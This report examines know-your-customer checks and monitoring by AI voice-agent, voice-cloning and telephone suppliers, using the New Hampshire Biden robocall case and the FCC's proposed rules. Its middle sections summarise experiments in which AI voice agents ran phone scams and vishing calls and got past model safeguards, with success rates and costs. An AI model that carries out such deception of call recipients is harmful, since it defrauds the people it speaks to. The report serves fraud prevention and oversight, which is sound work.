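# Screening and monitoring the business customers of AI agent and voice platforms

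## How AI agents and voices are rented, and what each supplier can see

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken phone conversation. It uses speech recognition to turn the other person's words into text, a language model to compose a reply, and a synthetic voice to speak it. A business can rent a finished agent, or parts of one, from a platform, which is a company that rents out AI agents, synthetic voices or access to an AI model. The business customer, called the operator, decides whom the agent contacts and what it says.

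The trade is already large. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and an agent platform, says its platform has more than three million agents, according to TechDefused's *ElevenLabs activates insurance policy covering actions of its AI voice agents*. ElevenLabs' marketing page *Do more with voice across every part of your business* lists 100,000 calls a month for the mortgage lender Better. Sellers advertise ordinary uses such as customer support, appointment reminders and surveys, but the same functions would serve a fraudster just as well.

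Platforms have a few ways of keeping fraud off their services. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, they collect and verify a customer's identity and purpose before service starts and again when risk changes. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, proposes making their KYC duties more specific and uses bank identity rules as its model. Contractual control relies on the platform's terms, which list prohibited uses in a usage policy and let the platform suspend or end service. In technical monitoring, software or staff examine what a customer's agents say and do, and limit or stop them where necessary.

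### Setting up a campaign

A clinic that wants to remind patients of their appointments by phone might open an account with an agent platform, the company that joins the parts of a voice agent together and runs the conversation. Some platforms check identity before they allow any outgoing call. Retell AI approves some accounts automatically from their registration details, asks others for a government-issued ID through the verification company Persona, and reviews the rest by hand. Each person may verify only one account. In a thread on Retell's community forum, *Telephony / Phone Numbers Cannot enable outbound calls*, a customer had connected a phone number from another company but found outgoing calls still blocked. Support staff asked for the name of the customer's company, the use case, and documents or a website showing that the company was legitimate. An agent platform can therefore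 block calls even when it does not supply the phone line.

The clinic also pays through a payment company, which knows who paid, how much and by what means, but learns nothing about the calls. The means of payment can still be informative, and the FCC counts untraceable payment, such as cryptocurrency, as one of the warning signs that should prompt a phone company to look more closely at a customer.

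The clinic then sets up its campaign, which on the agent platform Vapi combines an agent, a phone number, a list of contacts and a schedule (Vapi, *Campaigns overview*). The list can hold up to 10,000 people, and dialing can begin immediately. Extra columns, such as name and appointment date, fill blanks in the agent's instructions so that each patient hears a personalized message.

Personalisation can go much further than names and dates. ElevenLabs' *Batch calling* describes columns that replace the agent's instructions, opening sentence, language or voice for a single recipient, if the operator has allowed this in the agent's settings. One batch could in principle contain as many scripts as it has recipients, so a reviewer who read only the agent's standing instructions would not know what each person would hear.

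The operator supplies the instructions, the contact list, the choice of voice and usually the phone number. The platform handles the dialing and the timing of the conversation, and keeps the records. On its page, ElevenLabs leaves compliance with telemarketing call law to the operator, which is a simple form of contractual control.

### From the agent to the person who answers

When a patient picks up the phone, several companies may be handling the call. Vapi's *Core Models* describes the platform as a layer over three replaceable modules: a transcriber, a language model and a voice. The transcriber turns the patient's speech into text, the language model generates a reply and the voice speaks it, ideally all in well under a second. The language model may come from a developer such as OpenAI, and the voice from a voice-cloning company, which sells ready-made voices and also copies the voices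 of particular people.

Each of these companies delivers its service through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software use the service. By default, Vapi uses its own accounts with its suppliers, but an operator can connect its own accounts instead, according to Vapi's *Integrations*. In the default case, Vapi is the model developer's customer, and the clinic's requests are one stream among many. If the clinic connects its own account, it becomes the developer's customer and pays the developer directly.

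The call still has to reach the phone network. Vapi's free numbers only receive calls, so to place calls the clinic must bring a number from a phone-service company such as Twilio, Telnyx or DIDWW, according to Vapi's *Phone Calling*. The company that first puts the call onto the public network is the originating provider. It may run its own identity checks. For example, Twilio's *Trust Hub* describes KYC checks that lead to a trust level, which gives access to services such as signed calls.

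Signing follows a set of US standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The originating provider attaches a digitally signed record to the call, containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that the grade reflects how much the provider knows about its direct customer's identity and right to use the number, not the content of the call. The grade can be wrong. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom, which carried the robocalls imitating President Biden's voice to New Hampshire voters, had put incorrect grades on spoofed calls after failing to run reasonable KYC checks.

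The direct customer may also be someone other than the clinic. A reseller buys access to a platform or phone network and sells it on, often under its own brand. The voice-agent seller 365agents has a separate section for such "white-label" partners in its help centre. In the same help centre, Weir's *Identity Verification (KYC)* introduces the identity check that 365agents runs before an agent goes live. Phone companies can ask resellers to identify their clients. Under Twilio's *SHAKEN/STIR Onboarding with the Trust Hub REST API (ISVs/Resellers using Subaccounts)*, a reseller files a profile for each client with supporting documents, an authorised representative and the client's phone numbers. If a reseller skips this step, the phone company knows only the reseller.

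An agent platform's place in this chain is unsettled. In May 2026 the FCC proposed reserving the word "origination" for the company that places a call onto the network with its own facilities, and asked how dialing platforms and cloud contact centres fit in. It gave the example of a software company whose product lets medical offices schedule automated appointment reminders. Such a company probably does not think of itself as a phone company, and it is unclear whether the existing rules treat it as one.

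### What each supplier can see and stop

The entries below show roughly what each company in the chain can see under default settings. Company documentation best supports the entries on prompts, audio and shut-off powers. What is listed for complaints, resellers and payment companies is mainly inferred from who deals with whom.

| Supplier | Identity documents | Prompts and transcripts | Audio | Call counts | Complaints | Payments | What it can switch off |
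|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Direct customer's, if it asks | Yes; OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days | Only if the model handles speech itself | Requests, not phone calls | Few | From direct customer | One end user, if the platform passes on an identifier; otherwise the whole customer |
| Voice-cloning company | Direct customer's, if it asks | The text to be spoken | The agent's side | Amount of speech produced | Some, through public report forms | From direct customer | A voice, the cloning tool or the account |
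| Agent platform | Operator's or reseller's | Yes | Both sides | Yes, for its own calls | Some | From operator or reseller | A campaign, outgoing calls or the account |
| Reseller | Its client's, if it asks | Depends on the access it has | Same | Usually | From clients | From clients | The client's account |
| Originating provider | Direct customer's; the end client's if the reseller files them | No | Carries it without needing to listen | Yes, with the numbers dialed | Yes, including official inquiries | From direct customer | Phone numbers, destinations or all outgoing calls |
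| Payment company | Account holder's | No | No | No | Disputed charges | Yes | Payments |

The operator sees everything in the table, but it is the party whose conduct is in question. No single supplier sees both who the caller is and what is said to everyone called, and either piece of information means little without the other. For example, a call in which the voice claims to be from a bank and asks about a suspicious payment is lawful if the operator is that bank, and probably fraudulent if it is anyone else. Neither a transcript nor a certificate of incorporation is enough alone to tell which.

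An agent platform with default settings comes closest to having a record of both who a customer is and what is said on its calls, since it may hold identity documents as well as recordings and transcripts. For calls made by a direct customer on a single account, it may have all it needs. But the platform keeps much less when an operator brings its own transcriber, language model, voice and storage. According to Vapi's *Data Flow*, recordings, transcripts and call logs then go to the operator, and Vapi retains only usage metrics and internal system logs. Audio and text still pass through Vapi's systems during the call, so Vapi could in principle monitor calls live, but it could not review them afterwards. If an operator spreads its work over several platforms, each platform sees even less of it.

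Operators have good reasons to want zero-retention processing, so a request for it is poor evidence of bad intent. According to ElevenLabs, the health company Everlywell uses it for calls that remind members of medical screenings. ElevenLabs does not offer its zero-retention mode for batch calls, so operators who need it must start each call individually.

Model developers face the same tension. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its abuse logs, and makes those customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some misuse becomes visible only across many interactions or accounts, while its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction alone. It has since added an option in which automated systems look for patterns across interactions and send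 its staff only limited alerts. This may catch some of the misuse in conversations that the earlier checks missed, but a model developer still does not learn which phone numbers the agent dialed or whether the clinic is real.

Suppliers' power to cut off service is just as uneven. A platform can send OpenAI a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the whole platform. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how companies that pass requests on to several model developers can relay such codes too. OpenAI recommends the codes but does not require them. It advises platforms to scramble any email address or account name used to make them, so that OpenAI can single out a user without knowing who it is. OpenAI currently uses these individual blocks against suspicious biological and chemical activity, and the documentation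 does not mention phone fraud as a ground for them.

The people called can do little to fill the gap, because they see a phone number and hear a voice, and nothing in an ordinary call identifies the platform, model or voice company behind it. ElevenLabs' *Safety* describes sign-up checks, automated classifiers, human reviewers and a public form for reporting abuse, but a person can use the form only after guessing which company made the voice. Many complain to the government instead, and the FCC receives more complaints about illegal calls than about any other subject.

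### Three kinds of bad customer

A fraudulent operator signs up in order to deceive people, so a usage policy will do little to deter it. It may give false or stolen identity details, and it has an incentive to choose the arrangement that lets its suppliers see the least. Identity checks can make it harder to sign up and give investigators leads, and monitoring can detect the fraudulent calls.

A careless but lawful business gives its real name and passes every identity check, but then calls people who never agreed to be called, or calls them at the wrong hour. This customer has a reputation and money to lose, so contract terms have some force, and simple automatic limits can prevent many of its mistakes. HighLevel's *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks* describes a marketing platform that rejects a call before dialing if the contact has opted out, if the local time falls outside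 set hours, or if no consent is on record. The automatic consent check covers only HighLevel's own forms. The business must manually confirm consent gathered elsewhere, and a careless one is likely to make mistakes at that step.

In the remaining case, the customer is honest but somebody else has taken over its account. Identity checks can mislead here because the documents are genuine but describe the account's owner rather than the person now using it. HighLevel asks for a new KYC check only when a business's ownership or legal details change, and a stolen password changes neither. A change in how the account is used can reveal the thief. The FCC's reasons for verifying a customer again include a dormant account suddenly sending large volumes of calls and a US company's traffic starting to come from a foreign internet address. Both signs fit a stolen account equally well. The platform should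 stop the calls at once and then help the customer recover the account, whereas a fraudulent operator would lose it.

### Agents that act online

Agents that fill in forms, send messages or use websites depend on the same chain, with one link changed. The operator still supplies the instructions and targets, and a platform still runs the agent on a developer's model. OpenAI's Computer Use tool, which lets a model operate software on a screen, runs through the same API as its text models, and by default OpenAI keeps abuse logs for both on the same terms.

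When an agent works online, the websites, email services and shops it deals with take the phone company's place. Each sees little beyond what the agent does on its own pages, and OpenAI notes that data sent to outside services falls under those services' own retention policies. The evidence of a single fraud may therefore be spread across a dozen companies' records. An ordinary web request also carries nothing like the signed grade on a phone call, so the receiving company often cannot tell which platform sent the agent, let alone which operator rented it.

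## Fraud with AI voices and the checks on voice cloning

Much of the fraud committed with AI voices consists of old phone scams run at a lower cost. A human caller can talk to only one victim at a time, while a recorded message can reach thousands of people but cannot answer their questions. A voice agent can reach thousands and answer their questions, because it holds a separate conversation on each call without a human operator.

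Cloning also lets a caller sound like a particular person. The FCC, in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against the political consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls, warned that a cloned voice can persuade people that a relative or someone else they trust needs them to do something they would otherwise refuse. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Rahul Sood of Pindrop described fraud against companies, including attempts to take over customers' accounts through call centers. He said that both the pace of such fraud and the believability of the voices had changed fundamentally, but Pindrop sells tools for detecting voice fraud and so has a commercial interest in that view.

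A scam can use automation or voice cloning without using both. A fraudster who poses as somebody's grandchild needs to sound like that grandchild but may make only one call. A fraudster who poses as a bank needs to make many calls but can use almost any clear voice. Consent checks at voice companies address only cloning.

### Experiments with automated scam calls

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested whether a voice agent could carry out the steps of a scam by itself. The team connected OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak, to tools for operating a web browser. They wrote instructions for five scams drawn from a list published by the Texas attorney general. A researcher played a credulous victim who handed over passwords and security codes. The agent then had to complete the scam on real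 websites, and the team counted a success only after confirming the result, such as money leaving a Bank of America account. They tried each scam five times.

| Scam | Successes in five attempts | Actions on the website | Length of call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
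| Transferring money from a bank | 1 | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Posing as the tax authority to obtain a gift card | 1 | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

Overall, the agent succeeded in nine of 25 attempts, or 36%, at an average cost of less than $0.75 per successful scam. There were too few attempts to compare the scams reliably. The costs also understate what a fraudster would spend, because they leave out failed attempts. If a failed bank transfer cost about as much as the successful one, each success would cost closer to $12.50, which is still little compared with the balance of most bank accounts.

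Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and others from the complexity of the bank's website. Fang and colleagues expected later agents to do better with both, and models have improved greatly since 2024. They wrote about a thousand lines of code for the agent, most of it to handle live speech, and agent platforms now supply that part ready-made. But the experiment did not test persuasion, because the victim had agreed in advance to believe everything.

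In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) built a system called ViKing for "vishing", or voice phishing, in which a caller talks people into revealing sensitive information. They tested it on human participants, and it succeeded with 77% of those who had received no warning about disclosing such information and 33% of those who were well informed about the risks. These rates may not carry over to real calls, because people in a study have less at stake than people guarding their own savings.

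The experiment cost $0.59 per call, and the researchers estimated that an attacker would pay about $0.39. At that price, each successful call would cost roughly $0.50 among people who had received no warning and $1.20 among the well informed. Synthetic speech from ElevenLabs made up 72% of the attacker's cost. Such calls would stay cheap even if speech became much more expensive, so a voice company can do more against fraud by refusing or closing accounts than by raising prices.

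*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes an agent that remembered its conversations with simulated victims and adapted its persuasion as they replied. Badhe found the models' existing safeguards ineffective against it. Because the victims were simulated, the result does not show how often real people would comply, but it suggests that platforms should not rely on a model to refuse.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that ViKing and ScamAgents mainly measured whether attacks work, what they cost and whether safeguards stop them, and did not examine how people judge the authenticity of a scam caller's voice. A scam may succeed more because of its script than its voice, and a success rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

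### What the loss figures can and cannot show

Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Imposter scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be someone else, accounted for $3.5 billion. This included nearly $1 billion lost to criminals posing as businesses, especially banks, and about $920 million lost to criminals posing as government agencies. The figures cover contact by text, email and social media as well as by phone, and the FTC did not estimate how much of the fraud involved AI.

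According to Quartz (2026), people filed about a million reports of imposter scams, roughly four in five of which involved no loss, and the median loss among the rest was $700. That is more than a thousand times the $0.39 that ViKing's designers estimated a call would cost, although a successful call in their experiment yielded information, not money. Reported losses are certainly lower than the true total, and an FTC official in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* called them just a fraction of actual losses because many victims never come forward.

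The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) included a section on AI in its annual report for the first time, covering 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The center received just over a million complaints in all, with losses of $20.9 billion, the trade publication PPC Land reported. AI therefore featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Family-emergency calls often target people over 60, and AARP, the association for older Americans, noted that older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses.

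Very little of this money is known to have been lost to scams with cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, while distress scams with cloned voices, such as a fake call from a relative in trouble, made up just over $5 million. Other frauds in the AI total may also have used synthetic voices, alongside fake profiles, forged identity documents and videos of public figures.

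The FBI's count covers complaints that mention AI, and a victim who didn't notice the AI has no reason to mention it. The bureau said its figures for complaints and losses could be too low. Overcounting is also possible, because a victim may wrongly blame AI for a skilled human impression, or may mention AI because the fraudster was selling a bogus "AI" investment. The published totals do not separate those cases.

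The FBI and FTC totals cannot be added together, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies and the same loss may appear in both. Neither total shows whether a fraudster rented a voice from a platform or ran free software on a private computer. The difference matters because a platform's checks can prevent only the first kind. Even a perfect count of scams with AI voices would not show how many would have happened anyway with a human caller.

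### The New Hampshire robocall

Official records describe, almost hour by hour, how one cloned voice was misused in political phone calls. The calls played a recording and involved no voice agent, but the man who ordered them relied on a chain of suppliers much like the one behind a voice agent. Several of those suppliers had a chance to notice something wrong.

On Friday, January 19, 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. The next morning Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs' software to record the script in an imitation of President Biden's voice, and sent back two versions about 75 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

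The message told Democrats to "save" their vote for November, as if voting in the coming primary would use it up. Kramer supplied a list of likely Democratic voters and chose the number that would appear on their phones, which he had found in public campaign-finance filings. The number belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence that told people to call that number if they wanted the calls to stop. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

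Voters began calling the former party chair almost at once. The chair reported the recorded calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning, and investigators traced them through the phone companies. On February 23, the magician told the press that Kramer had commissioned the recording. Kramer, who had said nothing in public before then, accepted responsibility three days later.

#### What each supplier could have noticed

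ElevenLabs' software imitated the president's voice in a clip that discouraged people from voting. The company might have blocked the clip by comparing the voice with those of well-known politicians or by searching the text for election messages. But it could not see the voter list or the false caller ID, and a clip like this could have been satire. According to Kramer, even the magician did not know how the clip would be used.

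Voice Broadcasting was much better placed to detect the scheme. It had the recording, the voter list, the caller ID and the client's name, and it added a sentence to the recording. Kramer said the company knew nothing of the scheme, but anyone who compared the message with the order form would have noticed that a consultant using someone else's phone number had ordered a call in which the president's voice told supporters to stay at home. Life Corporation, which shared ownership with Voice Broadcasting and supplied its calling equipment, could have made the same comparison.

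Lingo Telecom, one of the originating providers that took the calls from Life, carried 3,978 of them and gave every one the highest grade for caller ID without doing anything to check the number on those calls. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo relied on a one-page form from 2021 on which Life had ticked a box to certify that it would identify its customers and had a verified link to the numbers they used. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that Lingo also relied on its earlier research on Life and their 16-year relationship.

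The FCC concluded that proper know-your-customer checks would probably have uncovered the hoax, but that depends on which check Lingo made. A check of Kramer's identity would have turned up a real consultant with decades of campaign work and nothing obviously suspicious. He would have immediately failed a check of his right to use the phone number, but even then Lingo might only have given the calls a lower grade, which would have made other phone companies more likely to block them or mark them as suspicious.

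#### How the cases ended

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for transmitting false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It had proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, which settled for $1 million. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that Lingo also agreed to obtain independent records of each customer's identity and line of business.

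New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, even though he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI. He also argued that the state's voter-suppression law did not apply because the national party had refused to sanction the primary, making it only a straw poll.

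The League of Women Voters and three individual voters brought a civil suit against Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. The three companies settled, and Kramer never appeared. A magistrate judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that Kramer's acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they rested on different laws and required a lower standard of proof. The judge calculated damages of $2,500 for each voter and tripled them to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. According to the League of Women Voters, the final judgment upheld all four claims and permanently barred Kramer from similar campaigns in any US election.

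Kramer said he would pay neither the voters' $22,500 nor the FCC's $6 million, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He received the largest penalty in the affair and was the least willing to pay. The suppliers were easier to penalize effectively because they had businesses to protect. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in any of these cases.

The terms for Life and Voice Broadcasting may be the most useful result for platforms. The *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) requires the companies to keep a signed statement for every caller ID and to use software that confirms that the client who signed it is the client using the number. An employee must then listen to the recorded message and approve or reject the campaign. If the review finds false numbers or threatening messages, the companies must end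 the contract without a refund, refuse the client's business in future and alert the authorities.

This kind of review suits a campaign that plays everyone the same recording. A voice agent composes its replies during the call, so a reviewer has no finished message to approve. An agent platform could still copy the check on phone numbers with little change.

Soon after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones. But in October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

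### Consent checks and the Consumer Reports test

To clone a voice, a customer typically uploads a recording of someone speaking. Software extracts the features that make the voice distinctive and can then read any text aloud in that voice. A customer can do this without the speaker's knowledge, so voice companies need a way to confirm that the speaker consented.

The simplest check is a tick-box: the customer confirms having the right to clone the voice, and the company creates the clone. This is a contractual control with no technical verification. It gives the company clear grounds to close an account if the statement proves false, and it may make an honest customer think about permission, but someone planning fraud will just tick the box. Lingo's form had the same weakness, and the FCC objected that it shifted the whole responsibility for compliance onto the customer.

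In a stronger check, the company displays a sentence for the speaker to read aloud, and software tests whether the words are correct and whether the voice matches the uploaded sample. Using a new sentence for each attempt makes an old recording less useful. Because the software must allow for colds, background noise and poor microphones, it sets a threshold for how close the match has to be. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine speakers. The check also excludes a few people with good reasons to clone a voice, such as patients who have lost their speech and want to restore it from old recordings.

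Even a perfect match shows only that the speaker agreed to be cloned, not that they approved what the clone is later used to say. An actor who agreed to narrate training videos may later find the clone used in a sales call. A thief who takes over the actor's account also gets a clone that has already passed the check.

In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration (IT Brew, 2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement and Resemble AI also had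 somewhat stronger protection, but the testers found neither reliable.

Consumer Reports later told a Senate subcommittee that many of the services did not collect identifying details about customers who made clones. If a fraudster falsely declares that the speaker consented, a company without those details can do little under its contract except close the account, and the fraudster can open another.

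The test showed how easily a customer could obtain a clone, but not whether the companies would have noticed if the testers had then used it for fraud. Some safeguards operate only at that stage. The results also describe the products as they were in March 2025. ElevenLabs' safety page now describes several safeguards, but the company's own description can't replace a repeat of the test. Buyers and regulators should not assume that the four products are still as open as they were, or that their makers have fixed the problem.

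### Blocked voices, watermarks and tracing

A company can refuse to clone voices that are obvious targets, whatever the customer declares. It stores a numerical profile of each protected voice, usually a politician's or celebrity's, and compares every new sample with the list. If a sample closely matches a profile, the company refuses the request or has staff review it. A check like this might have stopped the Biden recording at the outset.

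The list of protected voices has to stay fairly short, partly because false matches accumulate. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different voices once in 10,000 comparisons. With 100 protected voices, about 1% of innocent samples would trigger a match. With 1,000, almost 10% would, and with 10,000, about 63%. Better software lowers these rates, but no company could list everyone whose voice a fraudster might want to clone. The list will not include a grandchild or a firm's finance director, whose voices a fraudster needs for a distress call or a fake payment order.

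Other safeguards work on the finished audio. A company can add a watermark, a pattern that listeners cannot hear but that a matching detector can find. If the pattern survives, it is good evidence that the company's software made the recording. Watermarks are hard to preserve over phone calls because the network discards part of the sound and compresses the rest. Some companies may not use watermarks at all, so a missing watermark does not show that a voice is human.

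A classifier can detect synthetic speech without a hidden pattern in the audio. Developers train it on many examples of human and synthetic speech, and it estimates which kind a new recording resembles. Some classifiers can also estimate which company's software produced the recording. Pindrop analyzed the Biden message this way and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' speech engine, a finding the FCC cited alongside press reports. A classifier may be less accurate on speech from a voice system that was not among its training examples, and it will sometimes label human speech as synthetic.

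Detecting synthetic voices is also of limited use when many honest businesses use them. A clinic's appointment reminder and a fake bank call may come from the same software and carry the same watermark. A phone company can correctly identify both voices as synthetic and still not know which call to block. Detection is more useful when the caller claims to be a particular person, because a synthetic voice contradicts that claim.

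A voice company can also trace a recording to an account. Staff can search for the words in the recording if the company keeps records of what customers generate, or read an account code from the watermark if it contains one. The account may lead to a name, a payment and other clips by the same customer. The company can then cut off the fraudster's access and help the police, but only after someone has heard the call, kept a recording and worked out which company to ask. The text search will fail if the company has deleted the text under a zero-retention arrangement.

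The account holder may not be the person responsible. The voice company's records may lead only to an agent platform, which must then search its own records for the operator. In the New Hampshire case, a search of ElevenLabs' records could have led to the magician but not to Kramer. Emails, texts and a payment from Kramer's father showed his part in it. The magician said Kramer had asked him to delete the emails.

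### Scams that need no clone

Voice companies and agent platforms also offer stock voices, ready-made voices for any customer to use. The speaker has normally agreed to this, or the company has designed a voice that belongs to nobody. An operator who picks a stock voice uploads no sample, so there is no declaration to make, no sentence to read aloud and no profile to compare with a list of politicians. Consent checks therefore can't stop the operator from using the voice to defraud people, even if they work perfectly.

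This would suit many common scams. People rarely know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, and they expect a calm, professional stranger. The agent built by Fang and colleagues introduced itself as "John from Bank of America" and asked for login details, a role that did not require it to sound like any real person. Nor does a caller who claims to be from the tax authority or a software company's help desk need to sound like anyone in particular. According to the FBI's IC3, fake technical and customer support cost victims $2.1 billion in 2025, and government impersonation cost another $798 million.

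Nobody knows how many of those losses involved a synthetic voice, so they cannot be compared directly with the roughly $5 million that the FBI linked to distress calls with cloned voices. But they show how much money fraudsters can make without sounding like anyone the victim knows. Consent checks are still worth having because they protect people from having their voices cloned without permission. To stop a fake bank call that uses a stock voice, a platform has to notice that the agent claims to speak for a bank and check whether the customer behind it is a bank.

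## Verifying who the customer is

An operator can tell a platform that it is a bank, and the platform then has to find out whether that is true. Banks have long had a similar problem with customers who open accounts to launder money. Under US law, banks collect and verify certain details about each new customer, compare the name with government lists, and keep the records. The FCC wants phone companies to do much the same, and to check some customers again later.

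### The bank rule

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes US banks keep records and file reports that help investigators trace laundered money. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The FCC summarizes the resulting rule in its 2026 proposal.

Under the rule, a bank collects the customer's name, physical address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. For Americans, the identification number is a taxpayer number. Foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph.

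The bank then verifies these details. It can inspect documents, contact the customer, compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database, ask other banks for references, or obtain a financial statement. Records that the customer did not supply are especially useful, because someone who invents a person can forge a passport to match the application but will struggle to create ten years of credit history. Such records help much less against a stolen identity, which comes with a real history.

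Next, the bank checks whether the customer appears on a government list of known or suspected terrorists. It keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes, so investigators who discover a crime late can still learn who opened the account. Banks must also appoint a compliance officer, train their staff and arrange independent audits of their anti-money-laundering programs.

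Some of this procedure fits phone fraud badly. A bank may finish verifying a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account and can often hold doubtful money in the meantime. Nobody can take back a phone call, and the fake Biden calls all went out on one Sunday, so a platform should finish its checks before the first call. Terrorist lists are also unlikely to include someone who sells fake car warranties by phone. A platform would learn more by searching for court orders and regulators' penalties against the people behind a company.

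### The duty on phone companies and the Lingo list

The FCC already requires originating providers to know their customers. Its rule calls for "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, but does not specify which details a provider must collect. The FCC left that choice to providers in 2020 and declined to be more specific in 2023, according to INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association whose members include phone companies. Providers can therefore adapt their checks to their customers, but they may not find out that their checks were too weak until illegal calls have gone out.

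The FCC's 2024 settlement with Lingo Telecom over the New Hampshire calls was more specific. Lingo agreed to obtain each customer's legal name, place of formation, physical address and active phone number, along with records confirming them. It also agreed to get a federal employer number or business registration number where one applied, the name of the person authorized to act for the customer, and proof of the customer's good standing that was no more than six months old. Lingo also had to learn what the customer sold and confirm that the business had some public presence, such as a website, storefront or social media account.

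This list would expose many customers that have no real business and give investigators a name and address to start from. It might not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, because Lingo's customer, Life, was a real company that could have supplied everything on the list without mentioning Kramer. A provider that sells to other sellers also has to ask who those sellers' clients are.

### The FCC's 2026 proposal

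On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed more specific duties for all originating providers. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency's investigations had made clear that some providers were not doing enough to vet their customers. Much of the proposal consists of questions to the public, so the final details could differ. The table compares the proposal's main items with the bank rule and the Lingo settlement, as the FCC describes them. A dash means the FCC's description does not list the item.

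| Item | Bank rule | Lingo settlement | 2026 proposal: all customers | 2026 proposal: added for high-volume customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Legal business name, with records | Yes | Corporate formation records |
| Physical address | Yes | Yes, with records | Yes | A third party's record of the address |
| Identification number | Taxpayer number, or passport or similar for foreigners | Employer or business registration number, if applicable | Government-issued number | The FCC asks whether to require a business number |
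| Phone number | — | Active number, with records | A second number | Confirmation that the number is active |
| Good standing | — | Proof under six months old | — | Proof, such as a state certificate |
| Purpose | — | Goods or services sold, and a public presence | — | Intended use of the service, and a public presence |
| Internet address | — | — | — | The address from which calls will come |
| How long to keep records | Five years after the account closes | — | Four years after the customer leaves | Same |

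The four-year period matches the time limit for penalizing false caller ID and intentional violations of the robocall law. INCOMPAS accepts this period in principle, provided the FCC also sets data-security duties that small companies can afford.

#### Who counts as a high-volume customer

The FCC's proposal does not set a numerical threshold for call volume. In its Federal Register notice, the FCC (2026) suggests a threshold above the number of calls an individual would make from a personal account, which would include almost any business that uses a voice agent for a campaign.

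Fifty attorneys general of US states and territories responded through their national association, NAAG. Their *Reply Comments of Fifty (50) State Attorneys General* (2026) notes that phone companies often sell a separate, more expensive "dialer" plan for large numbers of short calls. The attorneys general found it puzzling that companies could disagree about which customers are high-volume when they already know whom to charge more. They would rather run the same initial checks on every business customer, which would avoid that disagreement, and then monitor the riskier ones more closely. INCOMPAS prefers tiers with a clear threshold, so that small providers serving mainly households do not have to run checks designed for large companies.

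An agent platform is well placed to use tiered checks because it can see how long an operator's contact list is before dialing starts. It could let a dentist call 50 patients after a simple check but ask for company records before a customer calls 10,000 strangers.

#### Warning signs

The FCC lists several signs that should prompt a closer look. They include untraceable payment, a virtual office or registered agent's address in place of a real one, a company address that belongs to a home or an unrelated business, a brand-new website or email address, and a company that is not registered in the state where it claims to be.

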